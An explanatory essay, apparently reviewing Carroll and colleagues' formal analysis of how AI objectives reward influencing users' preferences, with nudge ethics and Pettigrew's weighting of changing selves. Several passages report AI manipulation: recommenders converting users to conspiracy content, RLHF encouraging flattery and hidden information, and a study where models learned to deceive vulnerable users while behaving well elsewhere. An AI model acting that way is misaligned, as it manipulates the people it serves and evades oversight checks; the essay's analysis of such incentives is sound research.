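Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by letting the person's standards develop, but only as they would have without the AI. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and would have recovered by the next step, the ratings he would have given after recovering count from then on. This doesn't fix Derek's case, because without the AI he would have remained an ambitious man who wrote no poetry, and that man's ratings favor turning him into a poet. The objective also doesn't aim to help people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. If a client would never have questioned an unhealthy pattern of thought without therapy, the objective judges the therapy by the ratings of someone who never questioned that pattern.

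Under constrained real-time reward, the AI picks the policy with the highest real-time reward among those that do not influence the person. This protects both Bob and Derek. But in every example Carroll and colleagues tabulate, the resulting policy is inaction. Their examples offer the AI only two or three actions, most of which change the person, so the constraint may look more restrictive than it would for a recommender with millions of videos to choose from. A real recommender could hardly avoid all influence, though, so a usable version would need to allow a little, and its designers would again have to choose a distance and a limit.

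With myopic reward, the AI considers only immediate reward, so it never accepts a lower reward now to make the person easier to please later. It doesn't give the content to natural Bob, who rates it −100, but it would keep giving it to an already influenced Bob, who rates it 100. A myopic system is also less capable. For example, a tutor that plans one exercise at a time can't prepare a pupil for something harder.

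Under privileged reward, the designer chooses the version of the person whose ratings count. If the designer chooses well, Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective, but that choice is difficult for a system that will encounter thousands of different situations. Choosing a version also does not guarantee that the person will stay that way, and if the designer picks ambitious Derek, the AI turns him into unhappy Derek.

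### When an objective rewards influence

These failures have a common form, which Carroll and colleagues state as a definition. An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person:

P(θ_0, θ_1, … | π*) ≠ P(θ_0, θ_1, … | inaction), for every optimal policy π*

Because the definition says "every", an objective gives the AI no incentive to change the person if inaction ties for the best score, though the AI might still pick a policy that changes them. The definition also counts side effects. Earlier work used a narrower definition, which covered only whether an AI could gain by controlling the person's preferences directly. Initial reward is safe in that sense because the person's later preferences never enter the score. Derek's case falls under the broader definition, since the AI cannot get the best score without changing him.

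As written, the definition compares cognitive states only up to the start of the last step, so it would miss any change caused by the AI's final action. With a horizon of one, nothing would count as influence. The paper's examples include the state after the last action in the comparison, and the definition makes sense only if it does too.

Theorem 1 gives conditions under which real-time reward always creates such an incentive. It covers a simple class of DR-MDPs:

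- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and every action has a certain outcome.
- The person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the uninfluenced one, θ_u.
- The person reaches the influenced state, θ_i, only if the AI takes a particular action in a situation it is able to reach.
- The person can never go back.

The theorem uses the long-run average of real-time reward. For a policy π that starts in situation s with the person in state θ, this average is

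r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) · (total real-time reward over h steps)

Let s_0 be the starting situation and s′ the situation just after the AI has influenced the person. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s′, θ_i) − max r̄(π′, s_0, θ_u) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence the person. Then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the best available life after influence earns more per step than the best available life without it, a long enough horizon makes influence optimal.

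In the proof, the AI takes the shortest route to the situation in which it can influence the person, does so, and then follows π. It loses a fixed amount on the way, but its advantage afterwards grows at a rate of more than ε per step and eventually exceeds that loss. Because there are finitely many ways to behave without influencing the person, some horizon is long enough for influence to do better than all of them.

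Bob does not quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, because he returns to his natural state when the AI stops. If conversion were permanent, he would satisfy them, because his long-run average reward would be 100 per step as a conspiracy theorist and 10 otherwise. The theorem depends only on how much reward the influence yields, not on whether it is harmful. A tutor that maximizes real-time reward would have the same incentive to get a bored pupil to love algebra.

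### Why no horizon is safe

The clickbait example is the standard objection to keeping horizons short, which Theorem 1 might suggest. A user at first rates clickbait above ordinary news, but clickbait disillusions them about the quality of their feed, and they then get less out of the feed. Suppose a trusting user rates clickbait 3 and news 2, a disillusioned user rates clickbait 0 and news 1, and lost trust never returns.

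A recommender that looks one step ahead serves clickbait immediately, because clickbait scores 3 points and news scores 2. Over ten steps, serving clickbait once and then news scores 3 + 9 = 12, because the clickbait lowers the score of each later news step to 1. Serving news throughout scores 20. The best plan is nine steps of news followed by one of clickbait, which scores 21, because no later steps remain for the clickbait to affect. A recommender that makes a new ten-step plan at every step never reaches the last step of a plan, so it always serves news.

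Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon can introduce other kinds of influence while it removes this one. A recommender needs time to build an addictive habit in a user, so a system with a horizon of one step could not plan to do it, while one with a long horizon might find that it pays. They therefore separate three effects of a longer horizon:

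- The AI becomes capable of kinds of influence that take many steps.
- Influence with an early cost has more time to pay off, as with Bob.
- Later costs of influence start to count, as with clickbait.

A single kind of influence can show all three. In one of their constructed examples, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person takes two steps that lose 10 points each, after which the rewards are 9, 8, 7 and so on. With a horizon of one step, influence is impossible. From two to five steps it is possible but not optimal, from six to fifteen it is optimal, and from sixteen onward it is not. A designer who tested this system at horizons of five and twenty would find no incentive to influence at either, and could easily miss the range in between. They also construct an artificial case in which influence switches forever between optimal and not optimal as the horizon alternates between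 odd and even.

Even a system's planning horizon can be hard to identify. A recommender may pick each video without planning, by choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest session. Since the company keeps retraining the predictor on the resulting sessions, each round improves the choice of video given what the system will recommend next. Carroll and colleagues prove that under mild assumptions this process converges on the same policy as full long-horizon planning. The assumptions include accurate predictions, which real platforms may not achieve. Still, a company that describes its recommender as myopic should also say how long a period its metrics cover.

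### The best policies side by side

The table gives the best policy under each objective in four of the paper's examples. The fifth example, about a personal trainer, is mathematically the same as Bob's.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step | Leave him alone |
| Final | Convert him | Make him a poet, but stop at the last step | News | Leave him alone |
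| Initial | Leave him alone, but keep him converted if he starts that way | Make him a poet | Clickbait | Persuade him to aim for 3 |
| Natural-shifts | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait | Persuade him to aim for 3 |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone, but keep him converted if he already is | Make him a poet | Clickbait until the user is disillusioned, then news | Persuade him to aim for 4 |
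| Privileged | Depends on which Bob | Poet if ambitious Derek counts, otherwise leave him alone | Clickbait if the trusting user counts, otherwise news | Aim for 3 if the original Charlie counts, otherwise 4 |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Persuade him to aim for 3 |

Derek's treatment under final reward is the strangest entry. The assistant keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops, presumably because stopping restores his ambition. Derek then looks back and approves of years he hated at the time.

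Where several policies tie, Carroll and colleagues show the one they consider least desirable. This makes myopic reward look worse in Charlie's case, because all of the AI's actions score the same over a single step. A system that broke ties in favour of inaction would leave him alone.

They also mark each policy as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and say that readers may disagree with their marks. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid an undesirable policy in every example. Both lead to inaction in almost every example, and the examples make inaction look good because nobody in them comes to serious harm if the AI does nothing. In the clickbait example, "inaction" means serving news. The researchers chose this default, which they call somewhat arbitrary, because a recommender based on upvotes would probably serve news. If the default were clickbait, constrained real-time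 reward would rule out switching to news if that changed the user.

Small examples like these can show that an objective sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail in practice. Real-time reward does well in three of the four columns, and someone who expects few cases like Bob's could reasonably prefer it to an objective that does nothing. Kanwal and Tran accept the main conclusion, that alignment remains underdetermined until somebody decides which of a person's changing preferences count, and respond by giving up the search for a neutral objective. They think that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that the practical task is to govern it.

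### Which objectives current training resembles

Developers rarely choose among these objectives deliberately, but Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods come close to particular ones, depending on who gives the feedback and when.

| Training method | Most similar objective | What the match assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning on total engagement | Real-time | A click is the user's rating at that moment |
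| Recommender that maximizes the next click | Myopic | Its metrics really do not look further ahead |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback, counting each word fragment as a step | Final | Raters start each reply in the same state of mind and judge it after reading |
| The same method, counting each reply as a step | Myopic | Training ignores the effect of a reply on later ones |
| Reinforcement learning on conversations that the user rates reply by reply | Real-time | The user rates their own conversation as it happens |
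| The same, with one rating at the end | Final | All conversations are the same length |
| Learning what a user wants first, then optimizing it over long simulated conversations | Initial | Learning what the user wants does not change it |
| Inferring a reward function from a person's demonstrations | Initial | Giving the demonstrations does not change the person |

The standard method for language models appears twice because the match depends on what counts as a step. If each word fragment is a step, the rater changes while reading the reply, then judges the whole reply in the state of mind it produced. This creates an incentive to flatter raters, sound authoritative or hide information, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy in chatbots can be understood this way. If each reply is a step, the same training is myopic, and a flattering reply is more like clickbait. Both descriptions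 predict flattery, so observing flattery doesn't tell us which is the better match.

All of these matches also depend on three idealized assumptions. The AI must have enough information to infer the person's cognitive state, for example from a long history of clicks. Any two people in the same situation and cognitive state must change in the same way. And training must cover the situations and cognitive states that the system will encounter in use. Where these assumptions fail, the learned reward function blends ratings from different people in different cognitive states. The closest objective is then privileged reward, with a θ* that may not correspond to any state a real person could be in. Carroll and colleagues therefore think their matches make current methods look better than they are, since an accidental blend is unlikely to balance a person's conflicting preferences well.

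Another gap is that Bob rates what the AI does to him, while the raters who train language models mostly judge conversations they are not part of. In that case the incentive is to influence the rater. The formal argument does not settle whether the resulting habits also change users.

Later work on language models supports the match with myopic reward. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) notes that developers typically reward models for individual replies rather than whole conversations. Researchers are trying to change this, and *InterMT* (2025) compares two ways of modelling preferences over long conversations. One uses judgments between alternative replies to the same conversation so far, and the other uses judgments between complete conversations. Training on the sum of the first kind of judgment would resemble real-time reward, and training on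 the second would resemble final reward. But a score for a complete conversation may still not reflect all of it. *MUSIC* (2025) finds that standard preference data mostly contrast conversations that differ in their last turn, which makes it hard for a model to learn what makes a conversation good overall.

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (March 2026) still described reinforcement learning over many turns with a user as an urgent and open problem. The aims are sensible, such as a model that asks what the user means before it answers. But success would lengthen the horizon from one reply to a whole conversation or more, and Theorem 1 predicts new incentives for influence as the horizon grows. If users also provided the feedback, the AI could change the people who rate it.

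Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users into giving positive ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This shows that training can produce targeted manipulation that nobody designed, and that a check on a small random sample of users could easily miss it. It is not a direct test of the theorem, because the simulation determined how vulnerable these users were and because winning someone's approval is not the same as changing what they want.

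## Accepting only influence that every version of the person would accept

ParetoUD, the last of the eight objectives, gives every version of a person a veto over influence, so a designer does not have to choose one version as the judge. A similar idea comes from the debate about *nudges*, ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options, such as putting the salad where cafeteria customers see it first.

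### Approval after the nudge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2008 that nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* (2017) gives some easy cases. A man with heart disease who forgets his pills is glad of his doctor's text reminders. A smoker who wishes he had never started quits because he can't bear the pictures on the packet. Both men wanted the result before the nudge and welcome it afterwards.

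The phrase does not specify when to ask the person. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) describes the test as an imaginary question put to the person after the nudge, when they have unlimited time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no irrational biases. They must be glad of both the nudge and the choice, because someone can like an outcome and still resent being steered towards it.

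If we ask people afterwards whether they approve of a nudge, the nudge itself may have produced their approval. Final reward has the same weakness, because influenced Bob would endorse his own conversion unless all that evidence and reflection undid it. Pettigrew credits the objection to a 2019 paper by Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul. In his example, a person prefers to stay child-free but, after adopting a child, would much prefer being a parent. If a government nudged this person into adopting, they would be glad, but only because adopting had changed what they value.

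One of Sunstein's hard cases is Mary, who prefers whichever health insurance plan is her default, whether it is cheap with limited cover or expensive with broad cover. Both defaults therefore pass the test. Sunstein admits that this may not be comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother. He still thinks the test is useful because it rules out any nudge whose result people would dislike, but he thinks somebody has to look directly at people's welfare to choose among the remaining options. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, likewise call the test indeterminate for life-changing decisions, since people may be happy whichever way they choose.

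In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2022) read the 2019 paper differently. They take it to defend influence that people approve of afterwards, and object that this standard would permit manipulation. They discuss researchers who recommended smaller plates in cafeterias to correct a visual illusion that makes people take too much food, and who argued that customers were just as satisfied. Fabian and Dold reply that plate size also signals how much it is normal to eat. The smaller plates may therefore have introduced a bias instead of removing one, and we can't tell which from the customers' satisfaction.

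### Approval before and after

One repair is to ask whether the person would accept the influence both before and after it happens. Natural Bob rejects the conspiracy content, so converting him fails this test. Pettigrew gives a counterexample to the simple form of this repair. He compares two people deciding whether to adopt, using illustrative numbers for how much each values the two possible lives.

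| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Nudging Happy Parent, the person from the earlier example, into adopting passes if the evaluator asks only afterwards, but fails if the evaluator also asks before. Unhappy Parent prefers parenthood at both times, so nudging them passes either way. But if they adopt, they will value their life at 12, when they could have stayed child-free and gone on valuing that life at 120. Pettigrew considers nudging Unhappy Parent illegitimate. He keeps the before-and-after test but applies it to weighted averages of a person's values at different times.

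### Approval by every version the AI could produce

Carroll and colleagues extend the idea from a single choice to a policy with many steps. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total of a person's ratings if the AI follows policy π and the person in cognitive state θ rates every step. In their Definition 9, a policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ in Θ

Θ includes states that would never occur under the policy in question, whereas the before-and-after test uses only the person's states before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues don't idealize the ratings, which are whatever a reward-learning method would infer from the person in each state, including their biases.

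Inaction always passes, because it is as good as itself by every version's ratings. Other policies often pass too, so Definition 10 adds a way to choose among them. A passing policy is *Pareto efficient* if no other passing policy is at least as good by every version's ratings and better by at least one's. ParetoUD accepts any policy that is both unambiguously desirable and Pareto efficient.

For Bob, only inaction passes the test. Each showing of conspiracy content lowers natural Bob's total by 110, so even one showing fails. Randomizing does not help, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of one showing lowers his expected total by 0.11. Influenced Bob would gain 200 from each showing, but his gains, however large, cannot offset natural Bob's loss. The result is the same if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, a case where initial reward and myopic reward would keep him one.

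Influenced Bob has no matching veto over inaction. Ten steps of it give him −1,000, the worst total he could get, but it still passes the test. Natural Bob gets his way because he likes the starting point, and the test contains no judgment that his preferences are more genuine.

### A case in which influence passes

Suppose the AI can also show Bob documentaries about how reporters check rumours, and that watching one puts him in a third state, curious Bob. The three versions of Bob rate each step as follows.

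| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content | AI shows a documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 | 25 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 | −60 |
| Curious Bob | 0 | −150 | 40 |

Influenced Bob dislikes the documentaries, but he dislikes silence on the subject more. Over ten steps, some of the AI's options have these totals.

| Policy | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob | Curious Bob | Unambiguously desirable? |
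|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | −1,000 | 0 | Yes |
| Five documentaries, otherwise nothing | 175 | −800 | 200 | Yes |
| Ten documentaries | 250 | −600 | 400 | Yes |
| Nine documentaries, one showing of conspiracy content | 125 | −440 | 210 | Yes |
| Eight documentaries, two showings of conspiracy content | 0 | −280 | 20 | No |

Showing Bob ten documentaries would change him, and every version of him prefers this to inaction. Pareto efficiency then eliminates two policies, doing nothing and showing only five documentaries, because all three versions prefer ten. It does not eliminate the policy with one showing of conspiracy content, because influenced Bob prefers that policy to ten documentaries, while natural Bob and curious Bob prefer the documentaries. ParetoUD therefore accepts both the ten-documentary policy and the one with conspiracy content.

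Carroll and colleagues describe the objective as guaranteeing no harm to any "self", but the guarantee covers only each self's total over all the steps. Each documentary gives natural Bob 15 points more than inaction, so nine of them more than make up for the 110 he loses on the conspiracy content. Because the order of the steps doesn't affect the totals, the AI could show the conspiracy content last and leave Bob a conspiracy theorist. A designer could prevent this by requiring every version of the person to approve of every step, but that would also forbid a tutor from setting hard early exercises that the pupil dislikes and later finds worthwhile.

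### When every version agrees and the person ends up worse off

Encouraging the Unhappy Parent to adopt is also unambiguously desirable, since the person prefers parenthood both before and after. Leaving them alone isn't even Pareto efficient. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example in Charlie, whom the AI can make anxious about dehydration. Under ParetoUD, the AI makes him anxious because he would rather drink more both before and after becoming anxious, although he rates his days lower afterward.

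Carroll and colleagues would find it hard to reject these results. In their example, every version of the person preferred inaction but influence led to higher ratings, and they criticized real-time reward for overriding that shared judgment. In the Unhappy Parent's case, every version prefers the influence, and the complaint is that it lowers ratings. Someone who thinks ratings can't be compared across states of mind can accept the unanimous judgment in both cases. Pettigrew does compare them, and if he is right, unanimous approval is not enough to make influence acceptable.

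### Which versions get a vote

ParetoUD takes influenced Bob's preferences into account when judging the documentaries, even though a policy of showing only documentaries would never produce him. If the designers removed conspiracy content from the AI's options, no policy could produce him, and ParetoUD would accept only the policy of showing ten documentaries.

Adding a version can do the opposite. Suppose the AI could also show Bob alarming material about screens, which would turn him into someone who rates inaction 0 and anything else −1. Every policy except inaction would then fail, even though this fourth Bob objects only slightly and the AI would have no reason to produce him. A language model can write almost anything, so it could probably turn a user into someone who opposes nearly every policy.

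Adding versions can make a policy harder to approve even if none of them is extreme. If each version had an independent 90% chance of approving a policy, ten versions would all approve about 35% of the time, and fifty about 0.5% of the time. Versions of one person are not independent, so they should all approve more often than this, but an extra version can never make approval easier. A designer would also have to estimate every version's rating, and one mistaken estimate could block a policy that every version would accept.

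Because a cognitive state includes moods, the smoker in the middle of a craving is also a version of him. That version could veto the pictures on the packet under the test that Carroll and colleagues propose, whereas in Thaler and Sunstein's test the evaluator imagines the smoker free of temptation before asking him about the pictures.

A designer might reasonably leave out versions that are very unlikely, or that only deception could produce. But leaving out the products of deception means deciding which influence is legitimate, and Carroll and colleagues proposed the test partly to avoid that decision. A company could also keep removing versions until its preferred policy passed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the test may also miss the people we aspire to be, because those versions may not be reachable. If someone hopes to become more patient and the AI can't help with that, the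 test leaves out their patient self. Including such selves would require still more judgments about which ones count.

### Inaction as the starting point

In the case of Mary's insurance, the test's result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If inaction leaves her on the cheap plan, moving her to the expensive one fails the test, because the Mary who is used to the cheap plan prefers it. The opposite move fails if inaction leaves her on the expensive plan. The test therefore supports whichever default is already in place. Choosing a baseline was already hard when it affected only the size of a score, and here the choice also determines which option passes automatically.

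Inaction is a worse starting point when something harmful has already shaped what a person wants. Kanwal and Tran point out that public health programmes treat the preferences behind smoking and substance use as legitimate targets for change, because addiction and misinformation helped form them. They also cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work, how much care they take on and how readily they speak up for themselves. They present these as cases where societies rightly shape preferences on purpose. They don't offer them as objections to ParetoUD, but the rule handles such cases badly.

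Suppose a careers assistant could encourage a woman to ask for a promotion. Years of discrimination have taught her not to want one, and she rates asking at −1 and keeping quiet at 0. With encouragement, she would rate asking at 50 and keeping quiet at −50. Her present self vetoes the encouragement because she prefers keeping quiet by one point, so the effects of the discrimination continue. The same problem arises with an addicted person who defends the habit, but not with a smoker who wants to quit even during a craving, since that smoker would approve of help.

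Taking away the veto is also dangerous, because if an AI may discount a preference based on its origin, somebody has to decide which origins are bad. Influenced Bob would probably say that propaganda had produced natural Bob's trust in the news.

### The objection from excessive caution

Kanwal and Tran argue that ParetoUD is too conservative because inaction always passes, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing in real settings. Their conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the fact that inaction always passes. Pareto efficiency eliminates inaction whenever another passing policy is better for some version of the person and worse for none, as in the case of the documentaries. The rule is cautious because it gives every version a veto. In Happy Parent, adopting is worse by 4 according to the person's values beforehand and better by 124 according to their values afterwards,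 yet the rule forbids encouraging it. Anyone who refuses to compare the two numbers has no basis for calling that prohibition a bad trade, but most people would at least want to know about the 124.

The rule is less restrictive when people want to change and remain glad that they did. Carroll and colleagues developed it with educational assistants and therapy chatbots in mind. If a pupil wants to understand algebra and later enjoys it, the tutor's influence can satisfy the rule, as long as no other version of the pupil objects.

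Carroll and colleagues concede that in many domains inaction may be the only option that passes this test, but they reply that this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all. The reply is persuasive for a conspiracy feed. If a person who has not yet used the feed rates every way of running it as worse than having no feed, the company should have to explain why the feed should exist.

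The test is less persuasive for the careers assistant, which fails because of a preference that discrimination produced, and for health insurance, where Mary will have some default plan whatever the designers decide. A veto from the fourth Bob, whom nobody intends to create, is also a weak reason not to show documentaries. When a system fails the test, its designers therefore need to find out which version of the person objected, why, and how likely that version is to exist.

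## Weighting a person's earlier and later preferences

Under ParetoUD, the woman whom discrimination had taught not to want a promotion could veto encouragement because she preferred keeping quiet by one point, even though with encouragement she would have preferred asking by 100. A weighted average of her two sets of ratings would take the size of each preference into account, so the careers assistant would encourage her unless her present ratings had more than 99% of the weight. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) defends this method for people making choices about their own lives. Carroll and colleagues consider it a significant advance but see difficulties in applying it to multi-step decisions.

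### Local and global utilities

A *local utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the person's values at one time. A *global utility* combines the local utilities from different times, and Pettigrew argues that people should choose by global utility:

global utility of an outcome = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the outcome's local utility to the person's self at time 1, α₁ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each self rates a whole course of life, so the method does not require adding up ratings step by step. If outcomes are uncertain, the person multiplies each outcome's global utility by its probability, using only their present beliefs.

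In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She currently values conformity only slightly more than self-direction. Police work allows little self-direction, so she rates it at 3 and conservation work at 5. Police training would teach her to value conformity more, and she would then rate police work at 10. If her past selves have no weight, her present self has weight α and her future self has the rest, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α). Conservation work would not change her values, so it scores 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7.

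In a 2021 summary, Pettigrew describes himself as a kind of corporate entity made up of selves with different values. In a project description for the University of Bristol, he compares combining the selves' utilities to combining climate scientists' judgments about future sea levels. He combines utilities rather than rankings because utilities are the reasons for the rankings.

Part of his argument for averaging is that a joint verdict should distort the individual verdicts as little as possible. Over three steps, natural Bob gives a total of 30 to being left alone and −300 to constant conspiracy content, while influenced Bob rates them −300 and 300. Suppose a joint verdict rates both courses at 0. An average with a weight of 0.6 on natural Bob rates them at −102 and −60. If we plot each pair of ratings as a point, the average is closer than the joint verdict to both natural Bob (274 units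 away instead of 301) and influenced Bob (411 instead of 424). For any verdict that is not a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self's ratings.

This argument does not determine which average to use. It also works only if a verdict closer to every self's is an improvement, and someone who regards influenced Bob as a product of propaganda will not want a verdict closer to his.

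### The weight that protects Bob

Let w be natural Bob's weight and 1 − w influenced Bob's.

| Total over three steps | AI always does nothing | AI always shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Influenced Bob | −300 | 300 |
| Weighted average | 330w − 300 | 300 − 600w |

The AI leaves Bob alone only if 330w − 300 is greater than 300 − 600w, which requires w to be above 600/930, or about 0.65. With equal weights, inaction scores −135 and showing him conspiracy content at every step scores 0, so the AI converts him. The threshold is the same for any number of steps, because each showing lowers natural Bob's score by 110 points and raises influenced Bob's by 200, which gives 200/(200 + 110).

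If we divide all of influenced Bob's numbers by ten, he still prefers the content to inaction, and by the same margin relative to anything else he might rate. But each showing gains him only 20 points, and the threshold falls to 20/(20 + 110), or about 0.15, so equal weights now protect Bob. Choosing equal weights therefore doesn't determine what the AI should do until someone establishes how many of natural Bob's points one of influenced Bob's points is worth. Unlike the test for normative ambiguity, averaging requires this conversion rate.

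This calculation also includes influenced Bob's rating of inaction, although he would not exist if the AI did nothing. Pettigrew counts only the selves who exist in the outcome under consideration, so Aneri's calculation left out the rating of 1 that she would give conservation work after becoming a police officer. Under this method, leaving Bob alone scores 30, because every self in that outcome is natural Bob, and converting him scores 300 − 600w. Inaction therefore wins when w is above the threshold of 0.45. If we divide influenced Bob's numbers by ten, inaction wins as long as natural Bob has any weight.

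Pettigrew's version suits someone choosing a career, but it would give an AI a reason to create whichever self gives the highest ratings. If influenced Bob rated the content at 1,000 per step instead of 100, natural Bob's preferences would need a weight above 0.9 to prevent his conversion.

### Putting two selves on one scale

Pettigrew compares utilities to temperatures. We can multiply all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, without changing the preferences they represent, just as we can give the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But it would be meaningless to average Celsius readings from the northern hemisphere with Fahrenheit readings from the southern one. Similarly, averaging the utilities of a person's earlier and later selves is meaningful only if they are measured on the same scale.

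The versions of the method differ in how much the two Bobs' scales must have in common. The threshold of 0.65 requires the same unit but not the same zero, because each Bob rates both courses. Pettigrew's version also requires a common zero, because it compares a life that only natural Bob rates with one that both Bobs rate. Adding 100 points to each of influenced Bob's totals leaves the 0.65 unchanged but raises the 0.45 to about 0.53.

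One way to set a common scale is the Zero-One Rule, which Pettigrew discusses. It gives each self's worst option 0 and best option 1. The two Bobs then have opposite ratings, and the threshold is 0.5 whatever numbers they started with. But this rule discards the strength of preferences. In the promotion case, one point of reluctance would count as much as the later gain of 100, even though the reason for averaging was to let the larger number count.

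We could also look for a difference that matters equally to both selves. Suppose natural Bob and influenced Bob mind toothache equally. If natural Bob rates a day without toothache 20 points above a day with it, and influenced Bob rates it 200 points above, we should divide influenced Bob's numbers by ten, which makes the threshold 0.15. It seems reasonable to assume that becoming a conspiracy theorist does not change how much toothache matters to someone. But we cannot use the ratings to confirm this assumption, because we need it to interpret them.

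### Setting the weights

Burri (2022) points out in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that Pettigrew's theory places almost no rational limits on the weights beyond requiring them to add up to 1. Pettigrew nevertheless argues that some weights are more reasonable than others. Drawing on Parfit, he gives more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, for example because they share more of its memories and values. This protects people from abandoning their values whenever another set would be easier to satisfy.

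He also gives weight to past selves if the present self benefits from their sacrifices. This could apply to Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food. If going without it for months has made her healthier, then on his view the assistant should still give her earlier request some weight.

Burri tests the rule about psychological closeness with two cases. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving his present self more weight supports signing. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. Under the same rule, she should choose the portraits. Burri thinks that Fernanda could reasonably give her later self more weight because its values are morally better.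 Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this, but then a moral judgment from outside the theory mostly determines the weights.

Psychological closeness also doesn't account for what caused a change in preferences, which matters a great deal for AI influence. Pettigrew's Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park with extreme rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but will probably hate it by then. His ninety-year-old self may be no closer to him than influenced Bob is to natural Bob, but it seems right to let his older self decide, because he will be the one on the rides. Erik's preferences change because he ages, whereas Bob's change because of the AI whose conduct we are judging.

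In a 2006 paper on prudence, the philosopher Krister Bykvist argues that we should judge such choices by how each person we could become would evaluate the world they would live in, rather than from a single moment. For Bob, this means comparing the 30 that natural Bob gives a life without the content with the 300 that influenced Bob gives a life full of it, which favours converting him. Carroll and colleagues object that the approach trusts the judgment of future selves, which is questionable when an AI may have shaped it.

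Parfit considered the opposite possibility, that it is rational to act on present aims without giving special weight to future ones. Carroll and colleagues liken this to initial reward. Parfit also discussed being *timelessly* concerned with one's life, evaluating it as a whole from no particular point within it. He rejected this as impossible in practice, because a person always evaluates from some particular time. The designers of an AI assistant would still have to choose the weights, even though the assistant is not at any stage of Bob's life and so might seem better placed to take a timeless view. They could consult Bob only at particular times in his life.

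### When the weights change along the way

How close an earlier or later self is to the present self changes as the person changes. Carroll and colleagues warn that if an AI reassesses the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans.

Derek's case shows how this could happen. He longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Suppose his assistant gives most of the weight to his current preferences. While he is ambitious, it plans a lifetime of poetry for him. Once he has become an unhappy poet, the new weights favour stopping. If stopping restores his ambition, the assistant starts again. It keeps switching between the two plans, even though Derek wanted to be a poet for life when he was ambitious and wanted no poetry at all when he was unhappy.

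Fixing the weights at the start would prevent this. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers ask which of his selves he feels closest to, fixing the weights could cause lock-in, as initial reward does.

### Earlier answers from economics

Economists faced this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Many assumed that tastes stay the same and explained apparent changes in other ways. According to Carroll and colleagues, John Harsanyi was the first economist to examine changing tastes and welfare in depth, in 1953. He based welfare on what people say they prefer rather than on an outside standard of what is good for them. To say whether someone is better off after their tastes change, he had to assume that we can compare their satisfaction before and after.

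In 1971 Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed a way to compare situations when a person's tastes depend on what they have recently consumed. Situation Z counts as better than situation A if the person can get from A to Z by steps, each of which they prefer by their tastes at the time. The method still compares situations that the person would judge by different tastes, but it requires only a preference at each step, without assigning numbers to those preferences.

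The method fails if a series of improvements can lead back to its starting point, because every situation along the way would then be better than itself. With only two situations, A and B, avoiding this requires that someone who prefers B while living with A still prefers B after getting it. Derek violates this condition because he prefers being a poet until he becomes one, and then prefers to give it up. The assistant kept changing his life back and forth because each change was an improvement by the tastes he had at the time.

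With three situations, checking each pair is not enough. The following person never regrets a step but can still go round forever.

| Person's current situation | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

This person moves from A to B, then to C, then back to A, and each time prefers the new situation to the one they left. The full condition therefore has to rule out cycles of any length.

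The method can't show which of Bob's two lives is better. Natural Bob does not want the content, and influenced Bob does not want it to stop, so neither starting nor stopping it is an improvement by his tastes at the time. There is therefore no circle of improvements, but also no path of improvements from one life to the other.

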